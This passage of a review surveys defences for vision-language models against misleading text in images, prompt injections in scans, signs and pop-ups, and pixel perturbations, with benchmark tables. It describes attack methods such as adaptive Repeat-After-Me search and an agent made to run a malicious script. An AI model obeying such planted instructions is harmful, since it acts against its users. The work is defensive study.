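| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

These totals depend heavily on SELF, which supplies more than half of the images and is by far the hardest of the three. QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on SELF from 17.1% to 63.7%. On the photographed SCAM images, GPT-4.1-mini was right 99.1% of the time without a defence, so that benchmark can't show whether a defence helps such a model.

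QuISE did much better than a prompt telling the VLM to inspect suspicious text before answering. The prompt had a recovery rate of 19% to 29% and a harm rate of 2% to 13%. Lu, Yin and Huang also ran Dyslexify with a CLIP model on the same images and found a recovery rate of 57.9% and a harm rate of 1.9%. This comparison is less direct because the underlying models differ.

The attacks again came from existing benchmarks, and nobody revised them to get past QuISE. Step 6 is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker, because QuISE returns the undefended answer whenever something goes wrong. If the VLM can read the misleading words but the OCR software can't locate them, the attack would remain in place. An attacker could also vary the wording, since a gatekeeper is more likely to notice a repeated word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) studies attacks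 that never repeat a word across a set of images.

### Stickers and signs in physical scenes

An attacker can also put the words on a real object for a camera to see. Iranmanesh and Liu tested this on a simulated household robot that fetches objects by name. They placed stickers with the name of the wanted object on other surfaces. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, but with so few episodes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 78%. Once the robot added the false label to its map of the room, the label stayed there after the sticker was out of view, and in some episodes the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

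The robot had no defence, and the attacker only needed to know what kinds of object it fetches. Iranmanesh and Liu had to add CLIP to the robot for the experiment. They report that the robot's standard object detector is not susceptible to the attack, because it does not compare images and text in a shared space. For a robot that handles a known range of objects, using such a detector may be a simpler defence than repairing CLIP.

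Two other studies tested defences against physical signs, but used signs with orders written on them, a kind of attack the next section covers. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, placed printed signs in the path of a real camera-equipped vehicle, and the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on each of six models. Masking all text found by OCR was the most effective defence, but it removes harmless text that a task may depend on, such as signs in public spaces. Masking only certain keywords preserved more useful text but let more attacks through, because the attack signs did not depend on those keywords. The attacker chose the wording in advance and had no contact with the deployed system, so could not adapt the attack by trial and error.

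*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested 20 kinds of written note in a robot's workspace. Without a defence, the notes succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Three simple defences reduced these rates by 75% to 100%. A 75% reduction would still leave Gemini at about 7%. Robots kept completing their tasks with the defences in place, but according to the study, masking text may interfere with jobs that require reading labels.

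### Telling useful text from misleading text

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, argue that most tests in this field reward a model for ignoring text altogether. For example, a model that cannot read would get a perfect robustness score on questions about which object is in a picture. A driving system, however, has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs at the same time. Waseda and colleagues' benchmark, RIO-Bench, therefore tests both abilities, and they use it to train a defence that learns when to use text. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead presents a vision encoder that reads or ignores text as instructed. This helps if the user knows in advance that the text is irrelevant, but not if one image contains both a useful sign and a false one.

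QuISE has a low harm rate, but it lowers a model's score on questions that require reading. On 1,000 such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its score. The harm rate of 0.8% does not reflect this loss because it was measured on attacked images in which the correct answer was visible without the text. On 9,006 predictions about clean pictures that required no reading, QuISE spoiled no correct answers. The agreement rule prevents a much larger loss on reading questions. With a single edited image and no second one to compare, the model kept 40.5% of its score. When three edited images had to agree, it kept 83.2%, but the recovery rate fell from 73.9% to 72.4%.

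The clerk's invoice is harder still. Suppose the supplier prints a false total beside the true one, and the clerk asks for the total due. Dyslexify would make CLIP worse at reading both numbers. QuISE would probably select both as relevant and replace them, leaving no total in either edited image. The answers from those images would then be unusable or would disagree, so the assistant would fall back on its first answer, which may be the false total. In the benchmarks, the false words contradict something else visible in the image, but the invoice shows both totals only as printed text, so the clerk would have to check them against the order.

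## Can defences stop a model from obeying instructions written in an image?

An instruction printed on an invoice, such as one to schedule a payment, has to override what the clerk asked the assistant to do, whereas a false total has to mislead the assistant only about a fact. Models often ignore such instructions even without a defence, so a test of a defence needs an attack that succeeds when the defence is off.

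### How much do models resist by themselves?

*Render Before Reading* proposes converting untrusted text into images because models are less likely to obey instructions shown in images. The paper first tested this with harmless instructions. It gave six VLMs two conflicting instructions, such as to write in French and to write in German, with one typed and the other shown as an image of text. When given only one instruction, the models almost always followed it in either form. When given both, they followed the typed one between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image.

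The proposed explanation is that developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, while images appear in training as things to describe. In support, the researchers found that the preference was largely absent in models before instruction training, and that it weakened when they fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions shown as images. A developer who trains a model to act on what it sees on a screen might therefore unintentionally weaken this resistance.

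Even before defences are added, some models are less vulnerable to instructions in an image than to typed ones. *Reading Between the Pixels* found that typed attacks were about five times as effective as image attacks on GPT-4o and twice as effective on Claude, but that the two were about equally effective on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

Models often don't follow commands in images even when they can read them. Liu and colleagues asked models to transcribe commands planted in page images, and separately checked whether the models carried them out. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 91% of the commands to add a marker but carried out 38%, and transcribed 98% of the commands to reformat the answer but carried out 58%. GPT-5-nano transcribed just over half of each kind and carried out none. When given the same pages with a user message that permitted the operation, Gemini carried it out every time.

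The strongest models can look safe against fixed attacks, but the results are very different when an attacker searches for a better wording. In one test in *Render Before Reading*, seven prepared attacks, shown as images, never got GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 to call the attacker's function, although they succeeded in 55% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Repeat-After-Me: asking for the start of the reply

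Chen and colleagues tested their Repeat-After-Me attack on six VLMs, using 100 questions from DocVQA, a collection of questions about scanned documents. The attacker could add a line of text to the scan but not change anything else the model received. Three of the VLMs were commercial models that were current in the spring of 2026.

In the tool-call test, each document came with a different tool and a different goal for the attacker. An attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with exactly the right arguments, in the format that makes the surrounding software execute the call. Describing the call, or writing it out as Python code, did not count. In the privacy test, the system prompt held an invented person's private details, and the attacker had to get one particular detail into the reply.

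In these tests, "undefended" means that the model had no defence beyond the instructions in its system prompt. One system prompt included an instruction to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it, and the other included an instruction not to reveal the private details.

Earlier attacks of this kind describe a task for the model to do, as in *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 306 attacks on agents that operate computers and browsers. To obey, the model has to accept the words as a command, give them priority over the user's question, and work out the correct tool call. Repeat-After-Me instead asks the model to begin its reply in a particular way. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why this works better. First, each token of a reply depends on those before it, so once the model has begun a tool call or a sentence about a private detail, it is most likely to finish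 it. Second, the model can produce the requested opening and still answer the user's question. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activations, so this explanation is based only on the attacks' success rates.

The attack also adapts its wording. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposes variations, a judge scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the best variation for up to 1,600 queries per document. The researchers also started new searches from a library of wordings that had worked before. They added the components one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The first four columns of figures give the ASR for tool calls, and the last gives the ASR of the full attack in the privacy test.

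| Model | Described task | Chosen opening | With library | With adaptive search | Private detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

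Asking for an opening raised the average attack success rate from 8.7% to 31.7%, but it made almost no difference on the two most resistant models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Nearly all of the attack's success on those two came from the adaptive search. Without the search, a test would have found a 6% success rate on them, about an eighth of what a persistent attacker achieved. The comparison doesn't show how much of the search's gain came from revising the wording and how much from having more attempts.

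In the main test, the attacker knows the user's question and can query the same model. The attack weakens without these advantages, but still works. Injections built on Opus 4.7 and reused unchanged on other models succeeded on 20% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini. When the researchers kept the same model but moved the text to a different document with a different question, the rates were 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. A supplier would therefore not need to guess exactly what the clerk will ask.

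### Transferred pixel changes almost always failed

Chen and colleagues also tried three attacks that use computed pixel changes instead of a legible instruction. All three optimise the image on open models and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Two of the methods already existed. ARE uses four versions of CLIP, and CoTTA imitates a picture of an instruction. The researchers built the third, TransferEns, to give this approach a better chance. It uses three open VLMs, accepts high-resolution scans, and does not limit how much the pixels may change.

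ARE and TransferEns never succeeded on any model in either test. CoTTA's ASR was at most 1% for private details and 10% for tool calls. Chen and colleagues point out that misleading a classifier only requires changing one label to another, whereas a tool call requires a long string with no errors. Small differences in how models format and generate text may be enough to introduce an error. For an attacker without the target's weights, printed words worked far better for producing an exact tool call.

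### Can a person see the attack?

A person may notice instructions written in an image, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the attack still worked when the text was harder to see. When the text almost matched the colour of the page, the attack success rate fell from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. In the smallest type tested, the attack succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.5, 7% on Opus and 76% on Gemini. Placing the text elsewhere on the page also lowered the success rate, again much less on Gemini than on the other two.

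So a clerk who looks over each invoice has a reasonable chance of noticing text that would work on GPT-5.5 or Opus, but could easily miss text that works on Gemini. Nagaraja and colleagues reported an ASR of up to 64% for nearly invisible text on an older model, GPT-4-turbo. However, they sent the images without a question, so the model had no competing request to follow.

### Seven simple defences

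Chen and colleagues then applied seven defences to the images from the tool-call test.

| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Image-as-data prompt | Tells the model to treat words in images as data, never as commands | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tool-limiting prompt | Tells the model to call tools only when the user's current message asks for it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
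| JPEG compression | Saves the image again at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving and restoring resolution | Shrinks the image to half size and enlarges it again, which blurs text | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered text | A second model extracts the text, leaves out suspected injections, and passes the rest on with the image | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered text with warning | Also tells the model not to follow instructions that appear only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
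| Unfiltered text between warnings | Passes on all extracted text with the image, marked before and after as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The researchers state that they ran no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to get around the defences. They also give no figures for performance without an attack, so it is unknown how the defences affect answers to ordinary document questions.

A different defence worked best on each model. Halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but more than half of attempts still succeeded on Gemini. Each figure comes from 100 documents, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. For example, the 3% and 6% on Opus are too close to rank.

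The results for halving the resolution, which blurs the text, partly match those for type size. GPT-5.5 rarely obeyed small or blurred text, while Gemini obeyed both most of the time. Opus almost never obeyed the smallest type but still obeyed a quarter of the blurred injections. If blurring works by making the words hard to read, it will protect less as models get better at reading, and an attacker who expects it can use larger letters.

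Liu and colleagues found similar results in experiments with rendered pages. Enlarging the type and raising the page's resolution each made Qwen3-VL-8B at least 25 percentage points more likely to obey a command to replace its answer. Coarse pages also lowered the model's score on harmless questions, from 48.7 at the default setting to 42.2 at the coarsest. Using coarse pages would probably cause a similar loss on invoices with small print.

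### Is it the extracted text that helps?

Unfiltered text between warnings had the lowest average attack success rate of the seven, 10.7% across the three models, and at least halved the rate on each model. Taken at face value, this suggests that companies should extract the words from an image and give them to the model as text.

The experiment's design makes that conclusion doubtful. In all three text-extraction defences, the model still received the original image, including the injection. The filter could remove the injection only from the extracted text, which may explain why filtered text alone left an ASR of 46% on Gemini. Adding a warning to the filtered text cut the ASR from 46% to 16% on Gemini and from 19% to 3% on Opus, but only from 38% to 32% on GPT-5.5. Much of the benefit on Gemini and Opus therefore seems to come from the warning. On Gemini, the image-as-data prompt, which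 extracts no text, did about as well (14%) as the filtered text with its warning (16%).

The unfiltered version may work well because it repeats the attacker's text in a passage marked as untrusted, which explicitly labels words that also appear in the image. Chen and colleagues did not compare this version with one that kept the warnings but left out the extracted text, or with one that kept the extracted text but left out the warnings. Both comparisons would be needed to test this explanation.

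Replacing the image with extracted text could make a model more likely to obey the instructions written in it. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 89 documents containing planted commands to add a marker or reformat the answer. The model obeyed in 71.0% of cases when given the original text, in 41.8% when given text that OCR software had extracted, with some errors, from the page images, and in 1.1% when given the images themselves.

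The two studies' findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues used fixed commands that Qwen rarely obeyed in images, so converting them to text made them much more effective. Chen and colleagues used injections they had already optimised to work in images, kept the image, and added a copy of the text labelled as untrusted. The evidence supports adding text labelled as untrusted to the image, at least against an attacker who does not expect this defence, but it does not support replacing the image with unlabelled text.

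An injection is also harder for a filter to recognise when its wording looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors on two sets of web page pop-ups. Those from *VPI-Bench* state the malicious task openly. Their own pop-ups imitate routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, and hide the harmful link behind the button. Without retraining, the detector WARD-2B reduced the success rate of the open attacks to zero for both types of agent they tested. With the same detector, the agents still completed the attacker's goal 87% and 92% of the time on the imitation notices.

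SnapGuard, which combines phrases extracted by OCR with a measure of visual complexity, did better on the imitation notices, but nearly all of its alarms came from the complexity measure, so reading the words contributed little. A similar notice on an invoice might be a polite note about new bank details, and there is no obvious reason a filter would remove it.

### ARGUS: changing which instruction the model follows

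ARGUS (Lu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) shifts a model's activations to steer it away from obeying the attacker. It gets the direction of the shift from probes, which are linear classifiers that classify whether the model is following the user or the attacker. At each layer, a probe computes σ(w · a + b), where a is the activation for the last token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability that the model is following the attacker.

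To find a good direction, the researchers train more probes with weights at right angles to those of the first. Several of these also separate the two cases with more than 95% accuracy, so there are many directions in which to push the activation. Some directions that suppress the attacker's instruction also make the model worse at its task, so the researchers search for the combination that leaves the model most likely to answer the user's question correctly.

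In the original data, the users' answers were mostly single words and the attackers' answers were often whole paragraphs, so the probes might have learned only to tell short answers from long ones. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite both kinds of answer in short, medium and long versions before training the probes.

In use, ARGUS has three stages. For images on Qwen2-VL-7B, a separate probe at layer 6 first decides whether the input contains a planted instruction at all. If it finds none, ARGUS leaves the model alone. If it finds one, ARGUS adds the push α · v to the activation at layer 13 for every token of the reply, where v is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. For the first token, the strength α is fixed. For later tokens, ARGUS calculates the smallest push that is enough:

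α = max(0, d + τ), where d = (w · a + b) / ‖w‖

The number d is the distance of the activation from the boundary between the two cases, and is positive on the attacker's side. The target τ is the average distance, on the user's side, of the training examples in which the model followed the user. A push of strength α changes the distance from d to d − α, and setting the new distance equal to −τ gives α = d + τ. If τ is 2, an activation 3 units into the attacker's side gets a push of 5, and one 2.5 units into the user's side gets none because it is already past the target.

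Finally, a probe at layer 20 checks the last token of the reply. If the model still appears to be following the attacker's instructions, ARGUS discards the reply and returns a standard refusal.

In the image test, Lu and colleagues compared ARGUS with five other defences on 1,000 pictures. The planted instruction told the model to print a string of ten random characters, and an attack succeeded if the reply contained that string. The other defences included a system prompt that warned the model about prompt injection in general and an "ignore" prompt that told it to ignore all instructions in the image. They also included removal, in which an image-editing model deleted the instruction from the picture, and adversarial training, which taught the model to prefer responses that answered the user's question.

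| Defence | Attacker's instruction carried out | User's question answered, under attack | User's question answered, clean images | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | 0 |
| System prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| "Ignore" prompt | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Removal | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
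| Adversarial training | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

ARGUS stopped all but one attack in 1,000 without reducing the share of correct answers on clean images. Adversarial training also worked, but it lowered that share by nearly nine percentage points. Removal did slightly better than ARGUS under attack, but it took almost 13 seconds per image. On a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, removal also reduced correct answers on clean images from 65.5% to 57.2%. The drop might be larger on invoices, which contain legitimate instructions.

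The final filter accounts for part of ARGUS's result. With steering alone, the attacker's instruction succeeded 4.3% of the time. The filter catches almost all of these remaining attacks by refusing to answer, so a supplier could still stop the clerk from getting an answer about that invoice.

### How far does the ARGUS result extend?

Every attack in the image test was a block of black text on a white background, joined to the edge of the picture. The training examples had the same layout but different wording. The detection probe was right on every test image, but the test included no instructions in faint letters, in a pop-up, or among the other lines of a document. Because steering starts only when the probe detects an instruction, it would not protect against any that the probe missed.

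The attack was also fairly weak. Without a defence, it succeeded on 25.1% of images on Qwen2-VL-7B and 8.6% on InternVL3.5-8B. Repeat-After-Me reached 100% on a newer and larger Qwen model, even though success required an exact tool call. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that ARGUS has not yet been tested against the strongest available attacks.

Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can't see the model's weights would find ARGUS hard to bypass. This is plausible, but neither the paper nor its supplement includes an adaptive test. Repeat-After-Me would be a useful trial because its injections let the model obey both instructions, first producing the attacker's text and then answering the user. Lu and colleagues trained the ARGUS probes on replies that did only one or the other. They mention a related limitation, that their experiments cover only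 one user instruction and one planted instruction at a time.

ARGUS also needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model could install it, but one that uses GPT-5.5 or Claude through an online service would have to rely on the provider to build in something similar.

### Why do warnings help some models and not others?

A warning prompt is the easiest defence to add, but its results vary more than any other defence's. The image-as-data prompt cut the attack success rate of Repeat-After-Me by more than three-quarters on Opus and Gemini, but by less than a quarter on GPT-5.5. The tool-limiting prompt had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, even though it specifically mentioned banners that dictate how a reply should begin. In Lu and colleagues' test on Qwen2-VL-7B, the general warning more than halved the attack success rate, while the "ignore" prompt raised it from 25.1%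 to 31.5%.

Lu and colleagues suspect that such prompts can draw the model's attention to the planted instruction and so make it more likely to obey. They did not measure attention, and the prompts did not always have this effect. On InternVL3.5-8B, the "ignore" prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 8.6% to 7.8%, and the general warning lowered it to 1.0%. But with spoken instructions, both prompts more than doubled the success rate on the audio model Kimi-Audio-7B.

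Another possible explanation is that models differ in how well their training has taught them to put trusted instructions above untrusted ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the user either permit or prohibit what the document requested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seldom carried out commands in images when the user had prohibited them, and always did when the user had permitted them. Qwen3-VL-8B carried out nearly all typed commands to add a marker or reformat the answer, even when the user had prohibited them. A warning can do little for a model that disregards the user's explicit prohibition. This difference in training seems to explain why some warnings have no effect better than attention does, but it doesn't explain why others make things worse.

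A warning also has to fit the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried three published warning prompts on a web agent that works from screenshots. The prompts lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 67–69% on *VPI-Bench* pop-ups with a download button, where the malicious request is explicit. But the rate rose from 92% to 97–99% on the imitation notices. The agent probably did not connect a warning about malicious instructions with what looked like a normal request to sign in.

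Worked examples did better than warnings in some cases. In-context defence, which shows the agent a few examples of how to reason about suspicious content, reduced the success rate of the imitation notices to 37% for the agent that works from screenshots. For an agent that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links, the rate was 91%, no better than with no defence. Both agents used the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so a result for one model may not hold when the software around it changes.

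Chen and colleagues also ran one experiment with warnings already in place. They simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a public chat channel. Its system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside data, and the software wraps every message from a stranger in further warnings. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own settings files. Typed messages alone, after a long adaptive search, never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Typed messages sent with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

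The attacker in this experiment controlled both a typed message and the image, while a supplier who sends only a scanned invoice would control just the image. But warnings that stopped every typed attack on GPT-5.5 gave little protection once the attacker could add an image. The researchers then used one of the images, with a typed message, to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script. A rule outside the model that blocked changes to the settings files would have prevented the overwriting, whichever instruction the model obeyed.

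## How well do defences withstand small optimised changes to the pixels?

Perturbation injection makes slight changes to an image's pixels, so there are no words for a filter to extract or a person to notice. But the changes have to form a precise pattern to work. Defenders can therefore disrupt the pattern before the model receives the image, or train the model to be less sensitive to it.

### How an attacker finds the changes

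To make the assistant report a chosen account number, the supplier has to search for a change δ that makes this output likely. Most tests of defences set the attacker an easier problem, which is to make the model give any answer except the right one:

maximise L(F(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula, except that the loss L now measures how far the output is from the correct answer y, so the attacker wants L to be large. The symbol ∞ means that ε limits the change to each pixel value separately.

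The standard method for both problems is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value a small step in the direction that helps the attack. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the attacker resets it to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. The attacker then recalculates the gradient for the altered image and repeats the process, often 100 times. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a value that starts at 120 can reach 124 in four steps but can't go higher.

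PGD is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights has to optimise the image on other models and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Transfer almost always failed against the commercial models in the Repeat-After-Me experiments.

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) mainly uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In its tests, more rounds and finer steps made the attack stronger. The paper also compares the vectors that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, computed for original and altered images. The images looked alike, but the difference between their vectors grew from layer to layer in the vision encoder and persisted in the language model.

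### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, write it as one problem inside another. Averaged over the training images, the developer has to

minimise over θ [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner part is the attacker's problem. For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD to find damaging changes, then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered images. Repeating the attack throughout training is expensive, so researchers often retrain only the vision encoder.

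TeCoA, from 2022, does this for CLIP by training the image encoder so that the vector for an attacked picture still matches the caption for the right class. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on ten sets of pictures. Ordinary CLIP was right 63.7% of the time on clean pictures and never under a PGD attack at 4/255. The TeCoA model was right 11.4% of the time under attack, but only 32.8% of the time on clean pictures.

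FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, tries to avoid this loss by keeping the encoder's vectors close to the original ones. Its loss for an image x is

the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

where E is the encoder in training and E₀ a frozen copy of the original. The formula contains no label, so any images will do for training. Because the new vectors resemble the old ones, a developer can put the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the language model. The attack inside this loss moves the encoder's vector, so FARE also trains directly against embedding-space attacks.

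Fu and Zhang compare TeCoA and FARE on nine sets of pictures at the smaller budget of 1/255. On every set, FARE was more accurate on clean pictures and TeCoA was more accurate under attack. On photographs of food, for example, clean accuracy was 83.9% for ordinary CLIP, 55.3% for FARE and 30.0% for TeCoA. Under attack, their accuracy was 0.7%, 11.7% and 13.9% respectively.

Malik and colleagues argue that such methods do too little adversarial training because they try to preserve what CLIP has already learned. They started from large encoders that others had adversarially trained on billion-scale collections of web images, then trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Encoder size mattered. Much of the robustness disappeared when they mapped the vectors of smaller robust encoders onto CLIP's.

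The next table shows results for LLaVA with three encoders. On COCO, the model captions photographs. The captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions written by people and can exceed 100. On TextVQA, the model answers questions about text in photographs and is scored by percentage accuracy.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
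|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Robust-LLaVA (largest) | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

The largest robust encoder preserved most of the caption score when attacks changed pixels by up to 4/255. But with this encoder, the model's accuracy on questions about text fell by nearly half, even on images that nobody had attacked. Reading depends on fine detail, and adversarial training makes the encoder ignore small differences between pixels. A company that used the encoder to read invoices would face this loss of accuracy on every page.

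*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit the loss of performance on clean images in another way. It adapts preference optimisation, a method developers use to make a language model favour one response over another. During training, the VLM describes a clean image and then an attacked copy of it. Training makes the first description more likely for the clean image and the second less likely for the attacked copy. A further term in the loss trains the model to give the first description for the attacked copy too. Giving this term more weight improves robustness but reduces performance on clean images. Training changes only the encoder, so the researchers could train it inside a small VLM and move it to larger ones.

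### Purification and image transformations

Purification changes the image and leaves the model as it is. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: signal processing, such as JPEG compression and smoothing filters; neural networks trained to remove perturbations; and generative models that reconstruct the whole image. It describes signal processing as simple and efficient but often less effective against adaptive attacks.

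DiffPure is the best-known generative method. It adds a little random noise to the image, which covers some of the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise step by step. According to Zhu and colleagues, later theoretical work found that the purified image can differ more from the clean image than the attacked image did. They therefore trained an image-editing model on pairs of attacked and clean images to teach it to remove attackers' changes specifically.

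A reconstructed photograph may be good enough even if small details differ, but on an invoice, a generator that redraws a blurred 3 as an 8 would change the total. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on captions and questions about images, so a company would need to check separately whether it preserves numbers on scanned pages.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing is unusual in offering a mathematical guarantee. The defence makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change the majority label can withstand. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p > ½ on a noisy copy, no change shorter than

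R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The guarantee holds for any attack within that length, including one by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

The length R is small compared with the lengths of attacks in this field. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the winning label has a probability of 99%, R is about 0.58. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attack that changes each of them by 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, more than ten times R. Certifying against every attack of this kind at the same probability would require a σ of about 2.6, and noise that strong would hide the picture.

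The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. The certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong, because the defence estimates p from a limited number of copies. It does not cover a printed instruction, which changes some pixels by far more than R.

The main obstacle for a VLM is the form of its output. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) observe in *PDA* that smoothing methods for vision-language models mostly deal with classification. An assistant that writes sentences may word its answer differently for every noisy copy of the image, so no single answer has a majority. One could restrict the output to yes or no, such as whether to approve an invoice, and certify that answer. This would protect the decision but not the account number in a payment.

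PDA applies the voting idea to the question instead of the image. It rewords the user's question several ways, splits each version into simpler questions, and combines the model's answers. This works with closed models and needs no knowledge of the attack, but five rewordings with four simpler questions each would require 20 VLM calls. PDA offers no certificate of the kind described above.

### SmoothShift: a comparison of fourteen defences

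Chen, Ouyang and Wu published the widest recent comparison in November 2026. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it covers two trained defences and twelve that act when the model is in use, including the researchers' own method, SmoothShift.

SmoothShift is based on an experiment with shifted images. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides an image into patches 14 pixels wide. The researchers moved attacked images sideways, wrapping the pixels that left one edge round to the other. In their example, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer, but a 14-pixel shift did not. A 14-pixel shift moves each patch to a neighbouring position but keeps the same pixels together, so the attacker's pattern still lines up with the encoder's grid. Two newer open VLMs, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, showed the same effect. Most shifts weakened the attack considerably, but shifts of one or two whole patches helped much less.

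The defence first smooths the image slightly by averaging neighbouring pixels, using one of three filters chosen at random, and then shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a random amount. On COCO at 4/255, smoothing alone gave a score of 65.30, the random transformation alone gave 93.95, and both together gave 101.94. The defence needs no training and no extra runs of the VLM.

The table gives a selection of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. COCO scores are again CIDEr and TextVQA scores are percentages.

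| Defence | What it does | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 115.13 | 14.95 | 48.61 | 10.92 |
| Robust LLaVA | Uses an adversarially trained encoder | 106.89 | 76.54 | 25.26 | 14.94 |
| AdPO | Trains the encoder with preference optimisation | 115.30 | 47.60 | 35.50 | 17.60 |
| Quantisation | Reduces the number of colour levels | 116.02 | 36.61 | 48.04 | 16.30 |
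| TVM | Rebuilds a smoother version of the image | 114.48 | 81.70 | 46.32 | 33.60 |
| Frequency compression | Discards fine detail | 115.35 | 91.84 | 35.69 | 28.96 |
| F3-v3 | Purifies images for VLMs | 100.72 | 68.85 | 31.58 | 21.20 |
| AOM | Uses added noise to find a cleaner vector | 111.98 | 88.42 | 46.89 | 34.14 |
| DPS | Corrects the answer using parts of the image | 104.16 | 13.99 | 43.84 | 11.98 |
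| DBD | Moves the image's vector away from the attack | 114.86 | 19.36 | 47.06 | 11.64 |
| SmoothShift | Smooths and moves the image | 114.25 | 101.94 | 45.78 | 42.42 |

SmoothShift recovered most of the caption score on COCO and most of the accuracy on TextVQA. It lowered scores by less than one point on clean COCO images and by 2.83 points on clean TextVQA questions. The scores under attack come from 500 images per dataset, so differences of a point or two mean little, but SmoothShift beat the next-best defence by ten points on COCO and eight on TextVQA.

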